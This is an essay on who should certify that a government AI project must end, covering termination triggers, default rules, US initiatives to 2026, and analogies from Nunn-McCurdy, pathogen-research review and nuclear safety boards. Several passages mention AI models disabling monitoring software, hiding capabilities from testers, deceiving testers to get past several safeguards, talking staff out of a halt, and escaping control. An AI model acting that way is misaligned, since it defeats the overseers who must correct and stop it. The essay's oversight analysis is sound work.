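# Who certifies that a state AI project must be stopped

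## What a termination trigger is and why someone must certify it

A termination trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a project to end if it is met. A state AI project is a program to build advanced AI that a government owns, directs or controls, whether its staff are officials or contractors. The law that sets up such a project might require work to end if a model proves able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or if the chance of losing control of a model exceeds a set figure. If legislators write the trigger at the start, before anyone's career, budget or war plan depends on the project continuing, they can decide what would require stopping without those pressures.

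A halt is a milder step, a temporary stop to training or use while someone examines a question. The staff, computers and trained models stay in place, and work can resume within days. Ending a project means breaking it up. Staff leave, other programs take over the computers, and somebody has to delete or lock away the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. Managers will presumably contest an ending harder than a halt, because a mistaken ending can destroy the whole program, while a mistaken halt delays it by some weeks.

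A termination trigger written in words about AI risk cannot work automatically, as an electrical fuse does when too much current melts it. People have to interpret phrases such as "loss of control", much of the evidence is secret, and the engineers who know the system best may disagree about what it shows. A law with a termination trigger therefore needs a certifier, the person or body whose formal finding establishes whether the project has met the trigger. If the law names no certifier, the decision falls to whoever is in charge at the time, usually the head of the project or the minister above them, and either can keep saying that the evidence is not yet good enough.

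### An invented example

In this fictional example, a country runs a classified national AI project, and its founding law requires the project to end if the chance that its next model escapes human control exceeds 1%. Shortly before training begins, the project's safety team puts that chance at 3%, while its managers put it at 0.2%. The country's intelligence agencies think a rival state is close behind.

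Both estimates come from people who work on the same system, yet they differ by a factor of 15. Nobody can check either one against past cases, because nobody has built this model before. If the two are averaged, the result depends on the method. The plain average is 1.6%, which ends the project. The geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), a common alternative for small probabilities, is just under 0.8%, which lets the project continue. A weighted average ends the project if the safety team's figure gets more than two-sevenths of the weight. Somebody therefore has to decide how much to trust each estimate, and that decision determines whether the project ends.

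Each estimate also has more than one possible explanation. The managers' figure may be low because they want to finish the project, or because they know of safeguards that the safety team has not taken into account. The safety team's figure may be high because its members are cautious by temperament, or because they have read test logs that the managers skimmed. A certifier who picks the wrong explanation could miss a real danger, which could lead to the release of a model that nobody can recall, or could raise a false alarm, which could give the lead to a rival whose own project may have no trigger.

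### Detecting, certifying, deciding and stopping

Discussions of "who can shut it down" often treat as one power what are really four functions:

- Detecting: noticing evidence of a danger, for instance a test in which the model tries to disable the software that monitors it.
- Certifying: finding formally that the evidence does or does not meet the trigger.
- Deciding what follows: choosing whether the project ends, halts or continues on some exceptional ground.
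- Carrying out the stop: cutting off the computers, securing the weights, withdrawing staff access and ending the contracts.

Criminal justice divides its work in much the same way. Police gather evidence, a jury decides guilt, a judge passes sentence within limits the legislature has set, and a prison service holds the prisoner. Few people would want the police to do all of these jobs, even if they trusted them.

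The job of detecting warning signs has to belong to the staff who run tests every day, because they will see a sign first and an outside body that visits twice a year may never see it. But those staff depend on the project's managers for pay, promotion and computing time. If the safety team's estimate could end the project, the managers would have a strong reason to interfere with it. Even a manager with no power to overturn an estimate of 3% can replace the people who made it with others who will estimate 0.2%.

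Detection on its own may also achieve very little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives who heard the staff's warnings also had a product to ship, which shows the gap a certifier would fill. OpenAI is a private company, so the episode is only a parallel to a state project.

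A certifier must be independent of the project, have the technical skill to read the evidence, and hold the security clearance to see it. Few bodies meet all three requirements. A panel of university scientists has the skill and independence but may lack clearance. An inspector general, a watchdog who works inside a government department, can see the evidence but may not have the training to interpret it. Legislatures and international bodies are also candidates, but each falls short in a different way.

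The rival state matters to the third function. How close the rival is has no bearing on whether the chance of escape exceeds 1%, but it may well bear on whether stopping is wise. Suppose the certifier privately concludes that the chance is 2%, judges that the rival makes stopping too dangerous, and reports that the project has not met the trigger. The certifier has then presented a political decision as a technical finding, and the legislature has no way to tell. Keeping the two functions apart forces anyone who wants to continue because of the rival to argue for that openly, or at least in front of the officials who must sign.

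A true termination trigger settles most of the third function beforehand, because the legislature has already decided that a positive finding ends the project. Since nothing is left to decide after the finding, everyone who wants the project to continue will focus on influencing the certifier. A weaker law, under which the finding obliges the head of government to choose and to give reasons, relieves some of that pressure but allows the project to survive a finding that it is dangerous.

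Whoever has physical and contractual control of the computers carries out the stop. If the project rents its machines, that may be a private data center company acting on a ministry's orders. The certifier does not need its own engineers for this, but somebody has to confirm afterwards that the machines are off and that no copy of the weights is still in use.

Dividing the work among several bodies slows the decision, and each may wait for another to act. A model that is already misbehaving can continue to do so before a hearing is held. One solution is to let the operators order a halt on their own authority, but let only the certifier make the finding that ends the project. A default rule would determine what happens if the certifier does not make that finding in time.

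### National projects in December 2026

No government has publicly described a state AI project that has both a termination trigger and a certifier. The closest examples are four US initiatives since 2024. Two concern programs that the government runs or would run, and two concern its dealings with private companies.

The earliest was a November 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress chartered. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" (Washington Times, 2024). The commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, and the secretary of defense to treat the goal as a national priority. The recommendation set no condition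 for stopping before the goal was reached. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, argued that if China reached AGI first, the United States would face "a perpetual strategic disadvantage". Anyone who accepts that will find it hard to accept a termination trigger, since any stop would then look like a permanent defeat. The managers in the invented example could make the same argument.

Critics of the proposal objected mainly to its form. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warned that a secret, military-led program would concentrate power in a few hands, feed public suspicion and perhaps set off the militarized race it was meant to win. They preferred the model of the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian. This choice matters a lot to a future certifier, because outside scientists could examine much of the evidence from an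 open program but almost none from a classified one. Chessen and Martell's plan includes heavy spending on safety research and rigorous testing, but it doesn't propose a stopping condition either, or say what should happen if the tests go badly.

The Genesis Mission is an existing program that counts as a state AI project because the government directs it, though its declared purpose is faster science rather than AGI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the order compares the challenge facing the country to the one that prompted the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy (DOE) is to combine federal scientific data, AI models and the supercomputers of its national laboratories into one research platform. DOE announced funding for the work in March 2026.

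Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) describes who runs the Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sets priorities, and Under Secretary Darío Gil leads the mission within the department. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides general leadership across agencies. His office also oversees the mission, so he both leads and supervises the work. The reported deadlines all concern building: at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days, a plan for bringing in data within 120 days, and a working demonstration within 270 days. The platform must meet classification and cybersecurity rules, which protect it from theft and espionage. None of the reported provisions names a risk that would end the mission or a person who would certify such a risk.

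Private companies build the most capable American models, and the government has so far relied on their promises. A federal order of June 2026 set up a 30-day window in which security agencies can examine new models with strong hacking abilities before release. Participation is voluntary, and the agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch, whatever they find, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

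On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to AI that is smarter than people. The companies promised four layers of control, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. They will monitor their models for dangers including cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

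The accord names several dangers, but it sets no level at which work must stop, and its only remedy is repair. The outside auditor does not certify that work must stop either. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and could truthfully answer yes even if those controls were reporting a 3% chance of escape.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that lawmakers might one day codify the measures. The White House announced no means of enforcement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Trump telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is an argument against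 outside inspection generally. The difficulty is real, and any certifier would face it, but it cannot be decisive, since the companies had just agreed to let outside auditors in.

In early December each company accepted a deadline of December 31, 2026, to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor, and one of January 31, 2027, to have minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

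The companies agreed those dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, while protecting the interests of Americans, according to Trump's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Force would be an odd certifier, because a finding that ended a leading American project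 would work against its main goal.

The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15, and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that one of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". Of everything in these initiatives, that subject comes closest to the danger in the invented example. Press accounts of the charter mention neither a stopping risk nor a certifier, and the Force did not take up new laws or rules at the meeting. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar trouble. The Force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

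## Writing the trigger and deciding what happens if nobody certifies

Even a highly qualified certifier could have almost no power if the legislature words the trigger badly. The wording determines what the certifier must find, who may ask for a finding, how long the certifier has, and what happens to the project if time runs out.

A trigger can name a measured event, such as a model passing a particular hacking test, or it can require a judgment, such as whether the chance of losing control exceeds 1%. With a measured event, the certifier only has to check that someone ran the test properly and read the result correctly. That leaves little to argue about, but legislators have to pick the test years ahead, and it may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A judgment can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but it can lead to disputes like the one in the invented example.

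A law can use measured events to raise the question of stopping and leave the decision to someone's judgment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a project under direct US government control. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set multiple, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for pausing, so that leaders hear of a danger before it becomes unacceptable.

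Someone has to bring a case to the certifier. If only the head of the project can do so, the certifier may never receive one, but if anyone can, opponents can delay the project with weak complaints. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause. A law could also let the certifier open a case itself, though that only helps if the certifier learns of the evidence.

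The default rule and the burden of proof cover different failures. The default rule applies when the deadline passes without a finding, however strong the evidence is. The burden of proof determines who loses if the certifier studies the evidence and still cannot tell whether the project is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse puts that burden on the project, which would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before each new stage.

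The law can also require a halt first and leave the decision on termination for later. A mistaken halt does far less damage than a mistaken termination, so it makes sense to order a halt on much weaker evidence. A halt also gives managers a reason to want a quick inquiry, whereas they gain from a slow one while training continues. But during a halt, staff drift away, a rival keeps working, and thieves can still steal the idle model's weights.

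### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

American law has a termination trigger for weapons programs, though it is based on their cost and not their danger. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 at first only required the Pentagon to tell Congress about large cost overruns, in the hope that bad publicity would restrain them. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 study *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* quotes Senator John Tower's complaint that this was like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks." In 2009 Congress added a presumption that a program with a very large overrun would be terminated.

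The trigger is a measured rise in a weapon's cost per unit, which program managers report every quarter. They calculate it in two ways, dividing either the whole cost of development, construction and purchase or the purchase cost alone by the number of units. If either figure rises 15% above the program's current baseline estimate, or 30% above its original one, the program has a "significant" breach, which the Pentagon must report. A rise of 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original is a "critical" breach, which sets off the presumption of termination.

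Congress added the original baseline in the defense act for 2006 because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by updating its estimate. Suppose a missile's original estimate was $10 million and the Pentagon later raises the baseline to $14 million. A critical breach would occur at $15 million under the original baseline, but not until $17.5 million under the new baseline alone. An AI trigger that compared each model with the one before it would need similar protection, since a project could make many small increases without ever meeting the trigger.

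After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must find the cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the program as planned, finish a modified version, or buy an alternative. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must then terminate the program unless he or she certifies to Congress in writing that:

- continuing the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
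- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
- the program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management structure is adequate to control costs.

The secretary has 60 days to certify, but they are counted only from the date a formal cost report to Congress is due. The Congressional Research Service calculated that certification could come up to 255 days after a manager first reasonably believed a critical breach had occurred, or 285 days if the report had to wait for the president's budget. An AI project could train and deploy another model in that time, so a deadline in an AI law should run from the first warning.

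While the secretary's certification is missing, the law also bars the Pentagon from committing funds to any major contract under the program, according to the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold*. The freeze ends only after Congress has had the documents for 30 days of continuous session. This is a sensible backup, because an official who ignores a duty to certify might also ignore a duty to terminate.

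If a program survives, the Pentagon must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun and withdraw its latest "milestone" approval, the permission to enter a stage of development or production. In most cases, the Pentagon cannot sign new contracts for the program until it has that approval again.

Even a numerical trigger can mislead. The Pentagon cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs of development were spread over fewer bombs, so the official cost per unit rose 17% and the program had a significant breach. By contrast, the manager of a Marine Corps helicopter program reportedly said the program had cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach." Managers of an AI project could likewise postpone a test they expected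 a model to fail.

Somebody also has to check the arithmetic. In September 2010 the Pentagon reported a "significant" cost breach in a program to destroy chemical weapons. Its cost-assessment office then reviewed the program and found that the breach was "critical", the more serious category.

The act may not cover a state AI project. The legal definition of a major defense program excludes any "highly sensitive classified program," according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), and a state AI project could well be one. But a similar law can still cover secret programs. Congress applied nearly the same five findings to major intelligence systems in the intelligence authorization act for 2010.

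### The Sentinel missile

The most prominent recent test of the act is Sentinel, the program to replace America's Minuteman III nuclear missiles. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach, which means a cost overrun of at least 25%. The first estimate put the overrun at 37% or more (Knox 2024, *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up*). A review then estimated that a modified version of the program would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the September 2020 estimate.

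On July 8, 2024, William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, announced that he had certified all five findings. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had delegated the job to him, a Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Department of Defense said LaPlante had led the review and was also responsible for Sentinel's milestone decisions, so one of the people in charge of the program certified that it should survive.

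LaPlante withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program. By February 2026, the estimated cost was at least $141 billion, and the first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028 (Military Times, 2026). The Air Force expected a decision on the new approval by the end of 2026 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). In September, more than two years after LaPlante certified that the earlier estimates were reasonable, the new cost figures were still not ready (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*).

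### Did certification become a formality?

There were 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, and the Congressional Research Service names three programs that ended after such a breach. The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter ended in 2008. The VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of military vehicle radios ended after Congress added the presumption of termination. The service's 2025 report cites a Pentagon count of 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012, which partly overlap with the earlier period, but does not give the number of terminations.

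The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the certification a "simple box-checking exercise" in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*. It counts four terminations among 37 breaches of both kinds since 2007, apparently by including a Navy program that ended in 2001. The low number of terminations fits the group's view. So does the choice of certifier, because the secretary usually wants the weapon and can override the presumption of termination by signing the certification. The group wants Congress to require its own explicit approval before a program with a critical breach may continue, either at the first such breach or after several.

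But perhaps most of these programs deserved to survive. A country may still need a weapon that costs more than planned. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came during production, when much of the development money was already spent and a replacement would have had to start from scratch. Serbu reports that the Pentagon also canceled a number of programs over cost when the act didn't force it to. The weakest programs may therefore never have reached certification.

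One way to test the two readings is to check whether programs that survived breached again. Few should have if the secretary's fifth finding, that management can control costs, was usually sound. Serbu gives figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Of 47 programs that had breached since 1997, 18 had breached more than once, including one satellite program that had breached four times. But most of those years came before 2009, and the figures include the milder breaches. A better example is the Navy's Remote Minehunting System, which had a critical breach in 2009, survived, and had another in 2015.

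This is fairly good evidence that the fifth finding was sometimes a formality. It is much weaker evidence about whether the country needed the weapons. The number of approvals can't settle that question, because an honest secretary and a compliant one could both have signed nearly every time. An outside certifier would have given Congress something to compare the secretary's findings with.

Legislators who copied this law for AI would also have to replace the findings it requires with findings about the danger the AI poses. Supporters of almost any national AI project could sincerely certify that it was essential to national security, however likely the model was to escape. This is especially so if they believed, as Commissioner Kuiken did, that losing the race would bring a permanent disadvantage.

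### Letting the funder choose the cases

The Nunn-McCurdy process starts when a number crosses a threshold, but American review of risky pathogen research depended on an official deciding to send a case to the reviewers. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for experiments that could make a dangerous virus or other microbe more transmissible or more deadly. It is usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight." Before paying for such work, a funding agency had to refer the proposal to a department-level review.

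The duty to refer applied to research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen of this kind. The framework did not define "reasonably anticipated," so each agency had to interpret the phrase. An agency that wanted to fund an experiment could avoid the review by concluding that the experiment did not meet this description.

By January 2023 the reviewers had received three proposals, all from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, takes the number as a sign that NIH was referring too few. That may be right, but this kind of research could also be rare. The reviewers could not tell which, because they saw only what the agencies sent them.

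GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that the framework fell short of effective oversight. GAO recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public more about its reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and as of December 2025 it had not carried out either one, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

A broader policy was due to replace the framework on May 6, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts that one day earlier, the White House issued an executive order giving its science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The order also called for suspending federal funding for this kind of dangerous work in the meantime, and NIH suspended its funding in June.

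The deadline passed in September with no policy, so the research stayed suspended by default, at least on paper. Reason (2025) described signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. Even with a default halt, someone has to decide which projects it covers, and an agency that reads the definition narrowly can keep most of its work going.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. A new independent body, which the funding agencies are to set up, must review work that only might produce such a result.

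Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and their institution must certify, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. Funding agencies must look for cases that the scientists missed and pass all the scientists' statements to the review body. Each year, the body may audit up to 25% of the statements that say a proposal falls into neither category. Under P3CO, the reviewers could not see decisions not to refer a project. The scientist who wants to do the experiment still makes the first judgment.

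The review body should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable." It only makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. But the agency cannot fund the work until the body has made one, so a late review keeps an experiment from starting.

Under the policy, scientists who find that research already under way may meet the definition of banned research must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report such work, they can lose their grant and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The word "may" means that suspicion is enough to require a halt. An AI law could likewise require engineers to stop a training run on suspicion and leave the certifier to decide later whether the project must end.

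The earlier suspension remains in force until the new reviews are in place and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. If the agencies are late again, the research stays suspended.

### The same trigger, drafted twice

The two triggers below are for the invented AI project from the previous section. In both, the safety team may raise the question, its warning starts a halt, and the certifier has 60 days to decide. They differ only in what happens if the certifier does not decide in time.

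The first makes continuation the default:

> If the safety team reports that the chance of the next model escaping human control exceeds 1%, training of that model may not begin for 60 days. If the certifier finds within that time that the chance exceeds 1%, the project ends. Otherwise training may begin.

The second makes termination the default:

> If the safety team reports that the chance of the next model escaping human control exceeds 1%, training of that model may not begin for 60 days. If the certifier finds within that time that the chance is 1% or less, training may begin. Otherwise the project ends.

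Suppose the safety team reports its estimate of 3%. The certifier asks for the test logs, and the managers spend seven weeks clearing them for release. On day 60 the certifier is still reading and has made no finding, so nobody has ruled out either the safety team's 3% or the managers' 0.2%. Under the first draft, training begins on day 61, while under the second the project ends that day, even though the evidence and the certifier's work are the same in both cases.

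Under the first draft, the managers gain from every week they withhold the logs. The second gives them a strong reason to hand over the logs on the first day, but it rewards obstruction by the project's opponents. A legislature that refused to fill vacant seats on a certifying board could end the project without showing that it was dangerous. The certifier might also sign a finding it did not believe so that its own delay would not destroy a national program. And if the certifier were the minister in charge of the project, the second draft would offer little protection, because the minister could sign as easily as a defense secretary can.

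Each draft also assigns the burden of proof. If the certifier reports on time that it cannot tell whether the chance is above or below 1%, the first draft lets training begin and the second ends the project. A legislature may want to treat such a report differently from a missed deadline, which may only mean that the certifier was short of staff or documents. If the certifier still cannot tell after a full examination, the project has failed to show it is safe. The law could end the project in that case but only extend the halt after a missed deadline, up to a final date. The legislature would still have to decide what happens on that date.

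## Giving the decision to an independent scientific board

A legislature that has written a trigger must still choose who applies it. Scientists from outside the project are an obvious choice. Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan for giving them that power over a government AI project. She based it on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development.

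### Halts that any technician can start

Under the plan, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run immediately by calling a designated colleague, the only other person who would have to act. Senior staff would take turns in this role. They would have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

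Longer halts need approval from more senior people. The staff who stopped the run might have an hour to send a written justification to the project's internal auditors and its risk monitoring team. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to resume training, unless someone had already resolved the concern at a lower level. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis, but only through the designated colleague. A remote switch would not work because the plan cuts the data centers off from outside networks.

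Hastings-Woodhouse gives junior staff this power partly because she thinks an organization's incentives naturally favor whoever gives the less cautious assessment. She points to Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cable. But a suspicion that a model is deceiving its testers is harder to check than a faulty car part and could take weeks to confirm, so much more depends on the people who approve the longer halt.

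She concedes that an insider could use this power to sabotage the project under the guise of safety. The project could instead let staff only request a halt, which the auditors or risk monitors would review quickly. But some researchers fear that a model could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and if it happened, even a quick review might come too late. She therefore treats letting staff halt the run immediately as the most cautious policy, and relies on senior approval after the first hour to limit sabotage. That seems reasonable for a single halt, but a saboteur could do more damage by stopping the run every morning, and the plan has no rule for that.

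### Permission to continue

The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints in the development of every model:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data;
- after pre-training, before the further training that refines the model's behavior;
- before anyone inside the project uses the model, for example to speed up research;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

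At each checkpoint the technical teams would present their safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. If the teams could not make the case, the project would go no further, even if they failed only because nobody yet knew how to show that such a model was safe. Resuming training after a halt would also take a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for minor, reversible decisions, such as approving a new testing technique.

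In the invented example, the managers would present their estimate of 0.2% at the first checkpoint, and the board would also hear the safety team's estimate of 3%. If starting training required a two-thirds vote of a five-member board, two members who believed the safety team's estimate could block it.

Congress would give the board its powers by statute. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise and the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts to have votes because in 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb but were not full members of it. She would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from gathering too much power. It could order a halt but would have no say in how to negotiate with a rival state afterwards.

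Two teams inside the project would support the board. An audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and would look for weaknesses in the rules. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint, but would have no part in deciding how to respond. In the invented example, this team would supply a third estimate, from people who neither run the project nor do its safety research, though the project would still pay them.

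### What the plan concedes and leaves open

Nuclear safety has recognized experts, but Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has settled what counts as expertise in the large-scale risks of AI. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts saw the risks very differently from those who did not. She would therefore choose board members for their understanding of catastrophic AI risk rather than their general record in machine learning.

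That choice could decide the board's verdicts in advance. Studying the danger may change people's minds about it, in which case her rule selects the better informed. But people may instead study it because they already have strong views, and then the rule selects those views. A correlation in a survey cannot show which explanation is right, and the project's managers will argue for the second.

She also concedes that the tests are immature. A model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, and in 2025 nobody could write a full safety case for a model far more advanced than those that existed then. She accepts that the project would probably have to pause until the research caught up. A president who wanted AGI before China would have little reason to sign such a law unless already convinced that the danger was serious.

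The plan doesn't specify the size of the supermajority or the length of members' terms. It has no rule for a president who wants to overrule the board, or for managers who resubmit a rejected safety case every month until it passes. It also sets no condition that would end the project. The board can refuse the next step indefinitely, but the choice to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly is left to the project's leadership, and Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of that leadership. A legislature could turn her board into a certifier by adding a rule that the project ends if, for example, the board has refused the same checkpoint for two years.

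### Advice that the energy secretary can refuse

The plan's method of appointing members draws on two American nuclear boards. One is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988 out of concern about how well the Energy Department was protecting workers and the public (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB's website.

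The law calls the energy secretary the "operator and regulator" of these plants, and the board advises the secretary. The department must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. The board's influence depends on secretaries not wanting to reject expert advice on the record. The best test of this arrangement would be how often secretaries have accepted the advice, but no public tally seems to exist.

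In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to the department's contractors, according to Defense Daily. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had struggled to get information since then. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the missing material included a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and documents about safety problems at the plutonium facility there. Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety. Congress later limited the secretary's power to withhold safety information, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns on nuclear weapons issues. An agreement in 2022 seemed to settle the dispute, but Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access* reports that it resumed in 2026.

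The law now requires the board to tell Congress every six months which of its requests the secretary has denied. Summers (2025), writing as acting chairman, reported no denials in the first half of 2025. In the next report, DNFSB (2026), the board again listed no formal denials but complained of delays. In an April letter, Lee (2026), by then the only member left, asked the department either to plan how it would meet her staff's requests or to deny them formally. In her July report, Lee (2026), she counted eight explicit denials in six months. She called the board's access problems "the most significant in its history", according to the Los Alamos Study Group.

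The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the Department of Energy also withheld schedules of highly hazardous activities. The department says the board lacks jurisdiction over what it requested. nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign alert, calls that claim false and quotes the law, which provides for "prompt and unfettered access".

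The board also lacks the three members it needs for a quorum. It had been down to two since January 2025, and only Lee remained when the acting chairman's term ended that October, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). A law for fiscal year 2020 stops most members from staying on after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Before leaving, the acting chairman let senior staff keep demanding reports from the department, Exchange Monitor reported. But the board cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum, and it still had only one member in late August 2026. The campaign alert blames administrations of both parties for the empty seats.

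Officials kept documents from the board's scientists, and presidents left seats empty, so no secretary had to overrule the board. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, empty seats would instead stop the project, because it could not pass a checkpoint without the board's votes. A president who wanted the project to continue would have to nominate members quickly. That is a strong practical argument for giving the board binding power, though this power would also let a hostile Senate stop the project by refusing to confirm anyone.

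### Binding rules for nuclear power

The other board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners make binding safety rules for civilian reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it perhaps the closest analogy to the board she has in mind. Nearly 3,000 employees apply the NRC's rules to the country's 54 nuclear power plants, and the commissioners make the final decision in disputes over licenses. The law does not require commissioners to have any particular qualification, so much of the commission's expertise comes from its staff. A small board of AI scientists would probably also need a large staff.

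A reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. This resembles the 1% limit in the invented example, but engineers can calculate the reactor's risk by breaking an accident down into separate failures and estimating how often each one happens. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and its backup fails to start one time in 100. Both should then fail about once in 10,000 years, as long as nothing disables the two together.

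An AI project has no long record of failures to use in such a calculation. Its safeguards also may not fail independently, since a model that has learned to deceive its testers might get past several safeguards at once. An AI board with the commission's kind of binding authority would have much weaker evidence for each decision.

Congress made expert judgment binding on electricity producers, but in 1988 it made such judgment only advisory at the government's own bomb plants. The weapons mission probably explains the difference. Federal ownership cannot fully explain it, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses the reactors of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. A state AI project that its supporters see as a race with China would be more like a bomb plant than a power station. A legislature that gave scientists a veto over such a project would be going further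 than Congress did for the bomb plants.

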